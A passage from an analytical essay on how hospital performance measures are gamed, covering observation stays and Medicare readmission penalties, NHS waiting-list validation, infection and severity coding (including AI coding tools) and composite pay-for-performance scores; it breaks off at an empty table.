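Albritton and colleagues suggest that some of those hospitals may have escaped penalties because they used observation this way. In *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023) report that observation stays were also longer at unpenalized hospitals, as one would expect if some were replacing more complicated readmissions. But a difference that appears in one subgroup and not overall could also be due to chance. The test would also miss a hospital that put more returning patients under observation regardless of how long ago they were discharged, because its use of observation would not drop on day 31.

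Wright and colleagues measured observation stays as a share of all hospital stays, which captures first stays as well as returns. In a sample of 7.2 million stays, the share rose from 2.2% to 4.0% for the three original HRRP conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for comparable conditions outside the programme. After penalties began, the share grew 0.02 percentage points a month faster for the targeted conditions, or about half a point over two years. When the programme added chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, they found no significant difference. Hospitals with penalties also behaved much like those without.

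Hospitals might have increased observation stays for all patients to reduce readmissions among those with the targeted conditions, and a comparison between conditions would not detect that. Wright and colleagues think this unlikely because readmissions fell noticeably less for the untargeted conditions, which suggests that hospitals were concentrating on the targeted ones.

MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018), requested by Congress, concluded that hospitals were not simply moving short stays into observation to avoid penalties. Part of its evidence was a comparison of recently discharged patients with patients who had not recently been in hospital, whose stays could not count as readmissions however they were labelled. Between 2011 and 2013, observation stays of 24 hours or more grew by 22.2% among recently discharged patients and by 22.1% per person across Medicare. If hospitals had been relabelling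 readmissions, these stays should have grown faster among recently discharged patients.

MedPAC's figures show that from 2010 to 2016 fewer patients with the HRRP conditions were readmitted, but more returned to hospital for some kind of care. Risk-adjusted readmissions fell by 2.8 percentage points. That rate leaves out observation stays and emergency department visits. When MedPAC added observation stays, the fall was 1.7 points, and when it added emergency department visits too, the total rose by 0.3 points.

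Some of the shift from admissions to emergency visits and observation stays could still be an improvement. Many patients would rather spend four hours in an emergency department than four days on a ward, and MedPAC put the cost of an emergency visit at about 5% of an inpatient stay and of observation at about 20%. It estimated that Medicare spent a net $1.49 billion less in 2016 than it would have if the 2010 pattern had continued, though it could not tell how much of that was due to the HRRP. Moving patients from admission to observation can save money even if they return just as often, but it should not earn a hospital credit for keeping them well at home.

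### Counting observation at both ends

Zuckerman and colleagues and MedPAC looked for observation stays among patients who returned to hospital. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, also included patients whose first stay was for observation. They used 8,944,295 hospital stays, including 1.4 million for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia, and compared the 15 months before the law with the period from the first penalties to the end of 2015. To avoid the problem of the longer claim form, they adjusted for only the first nine diagnoses.

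They calculated the readmission rate twice, first by the official rule and then with observation stays counted as both first stays and returns.

| Patients | Official rule | Change, in points | Observation included | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted conditions | 22.14% to 20.65% | −1.48 | 23.32% to 22.66% | −0.66 |
| Other conditions | 18.24% to 17.11% | −1.13 | 18.58% to 17.82% | −0.76 |
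| Targeted minus other | | −0.35 | | +0.10 |

Under the official rule, the targeted conditions improved by 0.35 points more than the others, a small but statistically significant difference that supporters of the HRRP could attribute to it. When observation stays are also counted, more than half of the fall in readmissions disappears and the targeted conditions do very slightly worse than the others, though that difference is not significant (margin of error −0.14 to +0.33).

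The fall in readmissions was small, so a modest number of uncounted returns for observation could account for a large part of it. Observation made up only 4.4% of first stays for the targeted conditions by the end, but including those stays hardly affects the result. When Sabbatini and colleagues counted observation only among the returns, the fall for targeted conditions was 0.72 points, compared with 0.66 when they also counted it among first stays.

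Whether the targeted conditions improved more than the others depends on which observation stays are counted. When they are counted only as returns, the targeted conditions still improved by 0.31 points more. This advantage disappears only when first stays under observation are counted too, mostly because the mix of patients in the other group changed. Observation rose from 14.1% to 21.3% of that group's first stays, and because its observation patients came back less often than its inpatients (roughly 14% against 19%), the group's average return rate fell. A calculation from the published rates suggests that this shift accounts for about half of the group's 0.76-point improvement.

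This is a fair way to count if the extra observation patients would once have been inpatients. If many of them were milder cases whom hospitals would previously have sent home, it makes the other conditions look better than they should and the HRRP look worse. Sabbatini and colleagues reasonably addressed this by repeating the comparison using only conditions in which observation made up less than 10% of stays, which left the mix less room to change. The results were nearly identical. They also compared hospitals in the HRRP with exempt ones and found that readmissions fell about half a point more at the exempt hospitals, with or without observation stays counted.

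So the official rate exaggerated the improvement by roughly a factor of two, on top of the exaggeration from the longer claim form. The evidence that the HRRP achieved nothing beyond the general trend is weaker, though it suggests an effect towards the lower end of the range of zero to one percentage point. These findings are compatible with the studies that found little deliberate relabelling, because a measure can mislead when an uncounted category is growing, even if nobody is using that category to improve the score.

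### Penalties or payment audits

Medicare had given hospitals another reason to avoid short admissions. It hires private firms, called recovery audit contractors, to review claims and seek repayment of money they think Medicare should not have paid. *Use of Observation Care in US Emergency Departments, 2001 to 2008* dates the start of these audits to 2006 and notes that short stays in the "wrong setting" soon became a primary target. If an auditor decided that a one-night admission should have been outpatient care, the hospital could lose the inpatient payment, a risk it avoided by putting the patient under observation instead.

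Wright and colleagues consider the audits a more likely cause of the growth in observation stays than the HRRP. The auditors did not distinguish between patients with conditions the HRRP covered and other patients, which would explain why observation stays grew at similar rates in both groups. The audits also put more money at risk. The auditors identified almost $3.65 billion in overpayments in fiscal year 2013, whereas HRRP penalties came to $521 million in fiscal year 2022.

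The rise and fall in audit pressure provides a rough check on the audit explanation. MedPAC's figures show observation stays increasing by about four or five per 1,000 people a year from 2008 to 2013. Medicare eased the audits in 2014, and the increase slowed to about two per 1,000 a year from then until 2016. The slowdown fits the audit explanation, but the "two-midnight rule", which took effect in October 2013, could also have contributed. Under this rule, a hospital should generally admit a patient as an inpatient only if it expects the stay to last at least two midnights, so some longer observation stays should have become admissions. Wright and colleagues looked for a change around October 2013 and found none.

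Audits don't fully explain the growth in observation stays either. Observation was already growing just as fast between 2008 and 2009, before the audits had gone nationwide, and it kept growing after they eased. Better tests and quicker treatment probably let hospitals treat more patients within a day, and Medicare stopped requiring inpatient admission for some procedures. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* (Sheehy, Locke and colleagues, 2023) concludes that most of the growth was an appropriate response to Medicare's own rules, and faults the readmission measure for leaving observation stays out.

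Wright and colleagues also argue that relabelling would cost a hospital more than it saved. Billing a stay as observation can cut the payment by over 75%, while the average HRRP penalty in 2018 was $217,000. If a typical admission brings in $10,000, a hospital would lose about $7,500 on each relabelled stay, and relabelling about 29 stays would cost as much as the average penalty.

This works against relabelling on a large scale, but not against relabelling a few carefully chosen returns. The penalty formula multiplies the cost of each excess readmission, and MedPAC calculated in 2018 that one excess heart failure readmission cost a hospital almost five times as much as the original admission. On the same $10,000, a penalized hospital would save nearly $50,000 in penalties by giving up $7,500. It would have to know that it was above the threshold, and the saving would arrive years later,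 which may be why so few hospitals seem to have done it. Some hospitals still had the incentive, though, and studies that average over thousands of hospitals could easily miss a handful that responded.

The audits and the readmission penalties also both favored observation over admission. The auditors discouraged short admissions, and the HRRP rewarded any fall in admissions among returning patients. A hospital that used more observation only to satisfy the auditors would still have improved its readmission rate. The designer of a score needs to know about other rules that affect the same label, since those rules can change the score without any change in what it is supposed to measure.

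### Counting days in acute care

The simplest fix would be to count observation stays as readmissions. Sheehy and Locke's team expect hospitals to resist, because Medicare would then treat the same stay as inpatient when calculating the penalty and as outpatient when paying the bill. Patients would have a similar complaint, because nights under observation would count toward the hospital's penalty but not toward the three inpatient nights Medicare requires before it covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility.

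CMS already has a measure, excess days in acute care, that avoids most of the problem. It adds up the time a patient spends back in hospital during the 30 days after discharge. CMS counts an emergency department visit that ends with the patient going home as half a day, rounds an observation stay up to the nearest half-day, and counts each day of an unplanned readmission as one day. A patient who has one emergency visit, 20 hours of observation and a four-day readmission therefore has 0.5 + 1 + 4 = 5.5 days.

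CMS then compares predicted with expected days, as it does for readmissions, but subtracts instead of dividing:

excess days = (predicted days per patient − expected days per patient) × 100

A hospital with 1.3 predicted days and 1.2 expected days per discharge has 10 excess days per 100 discharges. If it relabels a two-day readmission as two days of observation, the readmission count falls by one but the number of days stays the same. The hospital's score improves only if the patient spends less time there. This is usually desirable, but it gives the hospital some reason to send people home too soon.

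But the first stay still has to be inpatient, so the measure closes only one of the two gaps. In Sheehy and Kaiksow's figures for 2014, it would count the 53% of observation pairs that began with an inpatient stay and miss the 47% that began with observation. Like the readmission count, it would also miss problems after operations at independent surgery centres.

CMS does not base hospitals' payments on their excess days. Its July 2026 rule keeps the measure in the Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program, where a hospital loses a quarter of its annual payment increase only if it fails to submit its data or meet the other requirements. CMS is adding Medicare Advantage patients to the existing measures for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and will add a new one for diabetes in fiscal year 2029.

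The HRRP still counts readmissions, and the same rule extends it to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It will not count sepsis patients who return for observation, just as it does not count heart failure patients who do so now. The sepsis measure will start to affect payments in fiscal year 2030, after hospitals have received two years of confidential reports showing what it would have done to their payments.

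Adding sepsis may still close a different gap, because a patient with pneumonia who develops sepsis could plausibly be recorded under either diagnosis, and the choice can determine whether the HRRP covers the stay. CMS partly addressed this in 2015 by expanding the pneumonia measure to include some patients with sepsis, which more than doubled the number of cases. Once the programme covers sepsis directly, hospitals should have less to gain from choosing one diagnosis over the other.

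Paying by the narrow measure while publishing the broad one is a defensible compromise. Hospitals don't earn more by manipulating excess days, so that measure is a fairly trustworthy check on the readmission rate. If a hospital's readmissions fall but its excess days don't, the patients are probably still coming back. But the check achieves little unless somebody acts on it, and under the 2026 rule such a hospital keeps the full financial benefit of its lower readmission rate.

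### Removing patients from waiting lists in England

English hospitals can improve their waiting-time figures in a similar way, because a patient's wait ends in the statistics when the hospital closes the "pathway", the record that runs from referral to treatment. Hospitals close a pathway when they treat the patient or decide that the patient no longer needs to be on the list. They make such decisions through validation, in which staff check the records and contact patients to find duplicate entries and people who have died, had the operation elsewhere, recovered or changed their minds.

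In 2025–26 the NHS paid hospitals £33 for each pathway they closed through validation above a baseline number. Payments totalled about £18.8 million in six months. If all of that was paid at the standard rate, hospitals closed roughly 570,000 pathways above the baseline, on a national list of about 7.4 million.

Removing people from a waiting list can quickly change a hospital's score. Suppose 620 of the 1,000 people on a list have waited no more than 18 weeks, so the hospital scores 62%. If validation removes 50 people who have all waited longer, the score becomes 620 ÷ 950, or 65.3%. The hospital would then meet the interim goal of 65% for March 2026 without treating any extra patients. Old entries are most likely to be out of date, so even honest validation will tend to raise the score.

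These removals are hard to see in the published figures. The NHS reports how many people join the list and how many leave it after treatment or a decision not to treat. If a list of 1,000 gains 200 people and reports 190 leaving, it should grow to 1,010. If it has only 980 entries, 30 have gone without a reported reason, and analysts call these unreported removals. They include both validated closures and corrections to the data, and it is impossible to tell from the total how many of these people still wanted treatment.

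Supporters of the payment argue that an accurate list helps everyone, because hospitals otherwise waste appointments on people who don't need them, and that checking hundreds of thousands of records takes staff time that needs funding. Critics object that the NHS pays for a shorter list and can then present it as progress on waiting times. Removing duplicates does make the list more accurate, but comparing the cleaned list with last year's uncleaned one overstates the improvement, much as fuller diagnosis coding overstated the improvement in readmissions.

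Removal becomes gaming when the patient still needs the treatment. This could happen without dishonesty if, for example, a hospital sends a text message and treats silence as a wish to leave the list. Someone who has moved house, or who doesn't read English well, may lose their place after waiting a year. The £33 payment is the same for removing this person as for removing a duplicate record.

Someone outside the hospital can contact a random sample of patients whose waiting-list pathways were closed, to find out how many were closed wrongly. The share who still want treatment is the error rate. Tracking how many people return to the list within a few months would also help, although it misses anyone who gives up or pays for private care.

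The NHS could pay hospitals for each record they check, whatever the outcome, instead of for each closure. Under a payment per closure, a hospital that checks 100 records and properly closes 10 earns a third as much as one that does the same work and closes 30, assuming both are already above their baselines. Paying per check would cover the cost of the work without favouring removal. The NHS could then deduct money for wrongful closures found in the sample, and publish the 18-week figure both with and without the validated removals.

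## Choosing who records the data: infections, severity codes and death rates

A measure that covers the right events can still fail if the party recording them has a financial stake in them. Medicare usually learns what happened to a patient from the hospital's own claim, and the hospital's payment depends on what that claim contains.

### The 2008 rule on hospital-acquired conditions

Before October 2008, a hospital could earn more when a patient caught an infection there, because the infection counted as a complication and could move the stay into a higher-paying DRG. Congress told CMS to choose conditions that were costly or common, that raised the DRG payment when listed as secondary diagnoses, and that good care could reasonably have prevented. As CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Conditions* explains, Medicare now pays for a stay as though a listed condition were not on the claim, unless the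 patient had it on arrival. The list has 14 categories, including objects left inside patients after surgery, falls, severe pressure ulcers, and infections from urinary catheters and from lines into blood vessels.

The hospital's own coders, who turn medical notes into billing codes, mark each diagnosis Y if it was present on admission and N if it was not, with other codes for unclear and exempt cases. In the invented DRG from earlier, if an infection is the only major complication, the hospital gets about $10,130 when it is marked Y and $6,753 when it is marked N. If the patient has another major complication, the hospital gets $10,130 either way.

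The rule seems to have prevented few infections. A 2012 study by Grace Lee and colleagues, which used infection surveillance data instead of claims, found no measurable effect. Some researchers thought the lost payments were too small to change how hospitals worked. In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati explored another explanation, that hospitals may have avoided the loss by relabelling infections or not reporting them.

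### Comparing strict and lenient states

Relabelling is hard to detect in claims data. A hospital that reports many infections as present on admission and few as acquired in the hospital may be mislabelling them, but it may also be very clean, good at testing patients on arrival, or in an area where more people arrive infected.

Bastani and colleagues got around this by comparing states. By January 2008, 26 states required hospitals to report serious harm to patients, for reasons that had nothing to do with Medicare payment. Most of these systems asked for little detail. The researchers classed a state as strict if it required at least two of the following:

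- the patient's medical record number or billing number
- a detailed description of what happened
- the cause that the hospital had identified

Eight states qualified: Connecticut, Florida, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island and South Dakota. States with reporting systems could compare the reports with complaints and other databases, inspect hospitals on site, and fine those that misreported on purpose. Reports are much easier to check when they include the patient's record number, because an inspector can pull the file.

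Claims from hospitals in strict states showed more hospital-acquired infections and fewer infections present on admission than claims from hospitals in other states. The opposite would be expected, because hospitals in strict states had to investigate infections and act on what they found. They should therefore have caused fewer infections and been better at spotting those that patients brought with them. The table gives the raw rates, calculated from the paper's counts, for urinary catheter and bloodstream line infections in about 920,000 Medicare stays from 2009 and 2010.

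| Reported infections per 10,000 stays | Strict states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Present on admission | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Acquired in hospital | 8.6 | 7.8 |

After adjustment for patients' illnesses, past infections, neighbourhood and other factors, hospitals in strict states reported 12.1 fewer infections per 10,000 stays as present on admission and 5.2 more as acquired in hospital. Both differences were statistically significant.

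Differences between patients can't easily explain both figures. If people in the other states were more prone to infection, they should have arrived with more infections and also caught more in hospital.

### The assumptions behind the 18.5% estimate

The argument can be written as two sums. In slightly simplified notation:

reported as present on admission = p × (1 − e) + h × d

reported as acquired in hospital = h × (1 − d − u) + p × m

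Here p is the true share of patients who arrive with an infection, and h is the true share who catch one in hospital. Hospitals fail to label a fraction e of the arriving infections correctly, which includes a fraction m that they record as hospital-acquired. Of the infections patients catch in hospital, hospitals relabel a fraction d as present on admission and leave a fraction u off the claim.

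Bastani and colleagues assume that, for equally vulnerable patients, hospitals in strict states cause no more infections than other hospitals, and that they are no worse at labelling infections that patients already had when they arrived. If both assumptions hold, the pattern in the claims implies that hospitals in other states misreport more of the infections they cause, by relabelling them or leaving them out.

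To estimate the amount of relabelling, they need a third assumption, that after adjustment equally many patients arrive infected in both groups of states. Then p × (1 − e) is at least as large in the strict states. If the total is still smaller there, h × d must be smaller too, and the gap between the totals is a minimum estimate of the extra relabelling in the other states.

The gap was 13.4 per 10,000 stays for urinary infections and 2.26 for bloodstream infections. Over 6.9 million stays a year, that comes to 9,256 urinary and 1,561 bloodstream infections, or 10,817 in total. Hospitals outside the strict states reported 58,520 such infections a year as present on admission, so an estimated 18.5% of those were actually acquired in the hospital.

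This is a minimum in the sense that it is calculated as if hospitals in strict states never relabelled anything. It is also less precise than it looks, because the margin of error for bloodstream infections runs from 99 to 3,023 cases. When the researchers analysed the two infections together, they got the smaller gap of 12.1 per 10,000, which would mean about 8,400 cases, or 14%.

The cost estimate of $200 million a year is even weaker. About $173 million of it comes from bloodstream infections, at an estimated extra cost of $110,800 each, and the margin of error for that part runs from $2.2 million to $989 million. But Medicare pays mostly by DRG, so a changed label would often cost it much less than $110,800.

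Decent evidence supports the assumption about quality. Hospitals in strict states had lower death rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia (10.8% against 11.4% for heart failure, for example), and did better on all but one of the 26 measures of routine care compared. For example, they removed urinary catheters promptly after surgery in 87.8% of cases, against 85.6% elsewhere. But none of these figures measures infections directly, and a state might have passed a strict law because its hospitals had an infection problem. That would explain why they reported more hospital-acquired infections, even if hospitals elsewhere reported accurately.

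Bastani and colleagues dealt with this by using only the variation in strictness that they could predict from a state's taxes, public spending and labour laws, which presumably don't cause infections. The result held, and the method is reasonable, but states that tax and regulate more differ from others in many ways, and statistical tests can't rule out all of those differences as explanations.

The assumption about arriving patients is the most likely to fail. If the adjustment missed a difference between states, such as more patients outside the strict states coming from nursing homes with catheters already in place, then some of the 10,817 infections really were present on admission. The conclusion that hospitals there misreport more would still hold, but the 18.5% figure would be too high.

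### Chart reviews that disagreed

Two small reviews checked labels directly by reading patients' notes, and they reached opposite conclusions. Meddings and colleagues examined 80 records of catheter infections at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2010 and found that coders had wrongly labelled 18 of them, or 22.5%, as present on admission. In a 2012 review for CMS, Snow and colleagues examined a few hundred records from across the country and found very little upcoding.

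The Michigan figure is close to the 18.5% from claims, but it comes from one hospital system and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A national sample is more representative, but it includes few cases of anything rare.

A third review, *Assessment of Hospital Reporting of Present on Admission Indicators on Medicare Claims* (2012), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, looks reassuring. Its coders checked 5,491 labels on 698 claims from October 2008 and found that 3% were wrong, although 18% of the claims had at least one error. About a third of the errors involved diagnoses that were exempt from labelling or that hospitals wrongly treated as exempt. Another fifth involved chronic illnesses or conditions that were still developing when the patient arrived, such as pneumonia and urinary infections. In 50 of the 180 errors, the notes clearly contradicted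 the label.

But the watchdog checked labels for every kind of diagnosis, and most of them had no effect on payment. At the rates in Bastani and colleagues' data, 698 claims would include about six with an infection from a urinary catheter or bloodstream line. The error rate could therefore be much higher among the few labels that affect payment, even if it was 3% overall. The claims were also from the first month of the new rule, when hospitals had little time to respond to it.

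None of these studies shows that hospitals lied. Bayati told Waikar (2019), in *Why Hospitals Underreport the Number of Patients They Infect*, that the team had not tested for intent. Hospital staff told the researchers how errors happen. Coders rely on doctors' notes, which are often sparse, and are not allowed to take a diagnosis from nurses' notes, where signs of infection often appear first. Doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics without ordering the test that would confirm an infection. Some billing software selects the higher-paying option unless the coder changes it. Under the rules, coders should report unclear cases as hospital-acquired, but they have little reason to. Hiring one employee to check the coding can cost a hospital more in a year than the penalty.

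### Why larger penalties could make reporting worse

Bastani and colleagues argue that raising small penalties to prevent more infections could backfire when the hospital reports its own infections, because the hospital avoids the same penalty whether it prevents an infection or hides it.

Suppose preventing an infection costs a hospital $4,000 in staff time and equipment, and relabelling one costs $1,000, allowing for the chance of being caught. With a penalty of $500, the hospital does neither. With a penalty of $2,000, it starts to relabel. At $5,000, prevention would cost less than the penalty, but relabelling is still $3,000 cheaper than prevention, so the larger penalty has only produced worse data. If tighter checks raised the cost of relabelling to $4,500, the same penalty would lead the hospital to prevent the infection.

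Real hospitals are not so calculating, and some prevention costs very little. But the example also shows how weak checks hurt honest hospitals, which pay the penalty and look worse to patients than hospitals that misreport. The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program penalizes the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals, so each hospital that gets out of that quarter by relabeling pushes another one in.

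The argument is plausible but untested. The claims date from 2009 and 2010, before that programme's larger penalties began in October 2014. The programme now relies mostly on the national surveillance network, where infection-control staff apply standard definitions, so a billing coder's label matters much less. But the hospital still employs those staff and cares more about what they report. *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure*, a debate between specialists, credits the programme with stronger infection prevention but describes the infection counts as "levers of control" that now take up hospital boards' attention.

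### Severity codes

Hospitals also record how ill their patients are, and these records have affected what Medicare pays them since it introduced DRGs in 1983. Leemore Dafny's *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005) studied a 1988 rule change. Many DRGs came in pairs, and a patient qualified for the higher-paying one by having complications or by being at least 70. When Medicare dropped the age criterion, the price gap between patients with and without complications widened for many conditions. Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, then coded more patients as having complications, with the largest increases where the gap had grown most. Dafny found little sign that they gave these patients more care or admitted more of them.

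Age had one advantage as a criterion, which was that hospitals can't change a patient's age. Medicare dropped it because it was a poor guide to cost, but hospitals could influence the criterion that replaced it.

The current system has up to three severity levels for each type of stay. In *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (2024), Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues examined 37.9 million stays at 553 hospitals in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. Between 2011 and 2019, stays at the top severity level rose by 41%, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 people.

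To estimate how much of this reflected sicker patients, Crespin and colleagues modelled how hospitals coded stays in 2011. For each type of stay, the model predicted the chance of a top-severity code from the hospital and the patient's age, sex, race, insurer, existing illnesses and length of stay. For the patients of 2019, it predicted 19.4 top-severity stays per 1,000 people, 13% more than in 2011. The actual rate was 4.8 per 1,000 higher than predicted, and that gap makes up about two-thirds of the total increase. They put the extra payments in 2019 at $14.6 billion, including $4.6 billion from Medicare.

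They call this remainder upcoding, but their definition is broader than usual because it includes fuller recording of real illnesses. The largest increase was in heart failure, where the share of stays that listed a sudden worsening of one long-term form of the disease rose from 2.7% to 20.6% between 2016 and 2019. The illness can't have changed that much in three years. But many people admitted with heart failure do have a sudden worsening, so perhaps the hospitals had just learned to record the more specific code.

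Crespin and colleagues regard two-thirds as an upper limit, since patients may have become sicker in ways their data didn't capture, though the average stay remained 4.9 days throughout. The estimate could also be too low, because the model measures existing illness using diagnoses that the hospitals recorded themselves. If hospitals recorded more of those as well, their patients looked sicker and the model predicted too many top-severity stays. The estimate also depends on the assumption that upcoding did not change between 2015 and 2016, which the researchers had to make because of the switch to a new set of diagnosis codes.

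### AI coding tools

Hospitals now use AI to search patients' notes and test results for diagnoses they can bill for. In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of US health insurers, estimated that more complex coding had added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. About $650 million of this came from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into higher-paying categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). BCBSA found no matching increase in treatment. One of its examples is anaemia after major bowel surgery, which a program can detect from a single blood test.

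These insurers would benefit from paying less for such codes. The companies that sell the tools reply that hospitals under-recorded illnesses for years and the software is correcting this, and they blame the billing system for any problem (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The American Hospital Association, which has its own interest in the matter, calls the accusations unsubstantiated and accuses insurers of using them as a pretext for cutting payments (AHA, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). Even BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, Razia Hashmi, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding," though she thought upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

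The evidence that coding has changed is stronger than the evidence that AI caused the change. BCBSA's earlier analysis, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, found that one hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced its switch to AI, while the rating at other facilities in the state rose 0.9%. This comparison is useful but covers only one hospital. Nationally, BCBSA looked for hospitals whose billing resembled that of known AI users. If rising complexity is part of the evidence that a hospital uses AI, the analysis can't also show that AI raised the complexity. Top-severity stays had already risen by 41% before 2020 in the five states Crespin and colleagues studied.

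Checking patients' notes would help settle whether the added diagnoses are real. Fortune (2026) reports an audit of the hospital system with the steepest rise in one of the disputed codes. Fewer than 20% of cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is much stronger evidence of upcoding than any trend in claims, but the system was chosen for its extreme increase, so we can infer little from it about hospitals in general.

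Even if the tools find only real illnesses, they change what a severity code means. Once software finds mild anaemia in patients whom nobody would have coded for it before, the average patient with the code is less ill than the patients used to set the DRG price, and payers overpay until they recalculate the price.

### Palliative care and death rates in England

English hospitals had a similar opportunity with death rates, although the rates affected their reputations more than their payments. In the 2000s, the analytics company Dr Foster published a hospital standardised mortality ratio for each trust, which was actual deaths as a percentage of expected deaths, with 100 as the national average. Expected deaths depended on patients' age, diagnoses and other details in the hospital's records, including whether the hospital had coded them as receiving palliative care, which aims to relieve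 symptoms rather than cure the disease.

Including palliative care in the model was reasonable, because some patients come into hospital to die and a hospital with a hospice ward would otherwise look dangerous. But the hospital applied the code, and the line between palliative and ordinary care of a dying patient is blurred. Suppose a hospital has 120 deaths against 100 expected, so its ratio is 120. The model puts the chance of dying at 30% for each of 30 very ill patients, who therefore account for 9 of the expected deaths. If the hospital codes all 30 as palliative and the model raises their chance to 70%, they account for 21. With the same 120 deaths, expected deaths rise to 112 and the ratio falls to 107.

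A patient who became terminally ill because of poor care could also receive the code, and the hospital would then get credit for harm it had caused.

Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the English Midlands, became the best-known case. In 2009 regulators condemned its care as appalling, yet in the same year Dr Foster rated it the ninth safest in England and one of the five most improved over three years. *Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) reported growing evidence that coding had made death rates at Mid Staffordshire and some other poor hospitals look better than they were. Mid Staffordshire's ratio for patients with a broken hip was 19.87, meaning that they were apparently about a fifth as likely to die there as at an average hospital. Every other hospital in Dr Foster's top 30 had a ratio at least twice as high.

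Mid Staffordshire and several other trusts had sharply increased their use of the palliative-care code in the late 2000s as their ratios fell. It is unclear how much of the fall this explains, because the trusts were also changing other codes and may have improved some of their care. Palliative coding alone is probably not enough to explain the hip figure, since a hospital would have to multiply its expected deaths by five to cut a ratio from 100 to 20 that way. Giving patients who died a different main diagnosis would lower the ratio more easily, because their deaths would no longer count against hip fractures.

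The Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator, the official NHS indicator introduced in 2011, does not adjust for palliative care. It also counts deaths within 30 days of discharge, so a hospital can't improve its figure by sending dying patients home. A hospital that cares for many dying people may look worse than it should, so the NHS publishes palliative-care coding rates alongside the indicator.

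### Records that were harder to manipulate

Hospitals in the strict states still wrote their own infection reports, but a state official could trace a report to a patient's file. In Bastani and colleagues' comparison, just having a reporting system made no significant difference to how hospitals labelled infections. Requiring information about the patient seemed to help most, and requiring a detailed account of the event helped less by itself. Only five states required a record number and two required a billing number, so most states that collected reports could not easily check them. The researchers recommend that Medicare adopt the strict states' requirements and choose measures that are cheap to verify.

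Data are also harder to game when they are recorded before the admission, like the diagnoses from the previous year that the HRRP uses. Present-on-admission labels lack this protection because coders fill them in after the patient has left, when the hospital knows about every infection and what each label is worth. Testing patients on arrival would establish earlier whether they already had an infection, but a hospital that tested everyone would also find harmless bacteria and could bill for them as infections.

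Laboratory results are harder to alter than billing codes because doctors need them to treat the patient. Specialists have debated a proposed measure that uses these results to count bloodstream infections found after a patient has been in hospital for several days. Nobody has to judge whether a catheter caused the infection, which leaves less to dispute, but the measure also counts infections the hospital could not have prevented. A hospital can also lower its count by ordering fewer blood tests. If payment depended on the count, doctors would have a reason to treat a fever with antibiotics without testing, as some already do, and the laboratory record would become less useful for both treating patients and scoring hospitals.

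## Combining several measures into one payment

One argument for paying on a composite measure is that a hospital that can raise one score by relabelling patients may find it harder to raise ten. Another is that rewarding a single measure encourages staff to neglect everything else. But the same money spread over ten measures may be too little on any one of them to change what a hospital does. Little direct evidence shows that composites limited gaming, because researchers who evaluated these schemes mostly counted deaths or recorded treatments, which doesn't show whether the records were true.

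### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) formalize the worry about neglect in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The teachers may stop encouraging curiosity and teaching writing to drill whatever the test covers. The model assumes that people will do some work without extra pay and will divide it sensibly unless they are rewarded for doing otherwise. Under that assumption, a fixed wage can be better than performance pay, even if the test is perfectly reliable.

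A hypothetical ward team on a fixed wage works 10 hours a week, split evenly between teaching patients before discharge and watching for complications. The payer measures only the teaching. Neither task is much use without the other, so the benefit to patients in this example is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, or 5 × 5 = 25. If the payer starts to reward teaching, the team might work 12 hours and spend 10 of them on teaching. The measured score doubles, but the benefit falls to 10 × 2 = 20. In the strictest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where an hour of either task is equally tiring, any reward for teaching makes the team stop watching for complications altogether.

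Measuring the neglected task can fix this. With equal pay for both tasks, the team would spend 6 hours on each and the benefit would rise to 36. But if the team reports its own watching on a form, it could teach for 10 hours, watch for 1, and spend the last hour filling in forms that claim 6 hours of watching. The benefit would then be 10 × 1 = 10, less than when the payer measured only teaching.

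A second measure can also make the first one harder to game. A hospital can meet a deadline for giving antibiotics to pneumonia patients by giving them to everyone with a cough. If the payer also scores the share of treated patients who turn out to have pneumonia, overtreating this way raises the first score but lowers the second. Such pairs work only if the two measures come from different sources. If one coder records five measures, faking all five takes little more effort than faking one, and averaging them cancels out random errors but not a shared bias.

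Rewarding one task doesn't always harm the other. For a perfectly reliable measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay comes down to:

pay per measured hour = value of that hour − (unmeasured hours it displaces × value of each)

If an hour of teaching is worth £10, an hour of watching is worth £8, and each extra hour of teaching displaces half an hour of watching, the payer should offer £10 − 0.5 × £8 = £6 for an hour of teaching. But the tasks may support each other, perhaps because a nurse who teaches patients also notices their symptoms. If each extra hour of teaching adds half an hour of watching, the payer should offer £14. The payer should offer less for measures that are unreliable or that people can waste effort manipulating.

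### Averages and all-or-nothing rules

*A qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the Advancing Quality pay-for-performance programme* (McDonald, Boaden and colleagues, 2015) describes two common ways to turn a list of treatments into one score. The composite process score is the share of all due treatments that the hospital gave. The appropriate care score is the share of patients who got every treatment they were due.

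In a hypothetical example, ten pneumonia patients who all smoke should each get an oxygen check, an antibiotic within six hours and advice on quitting smoking.

| Patients | Oxygen check | Prompt antibiotic | Smoking advice | Treatments given | Patients with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
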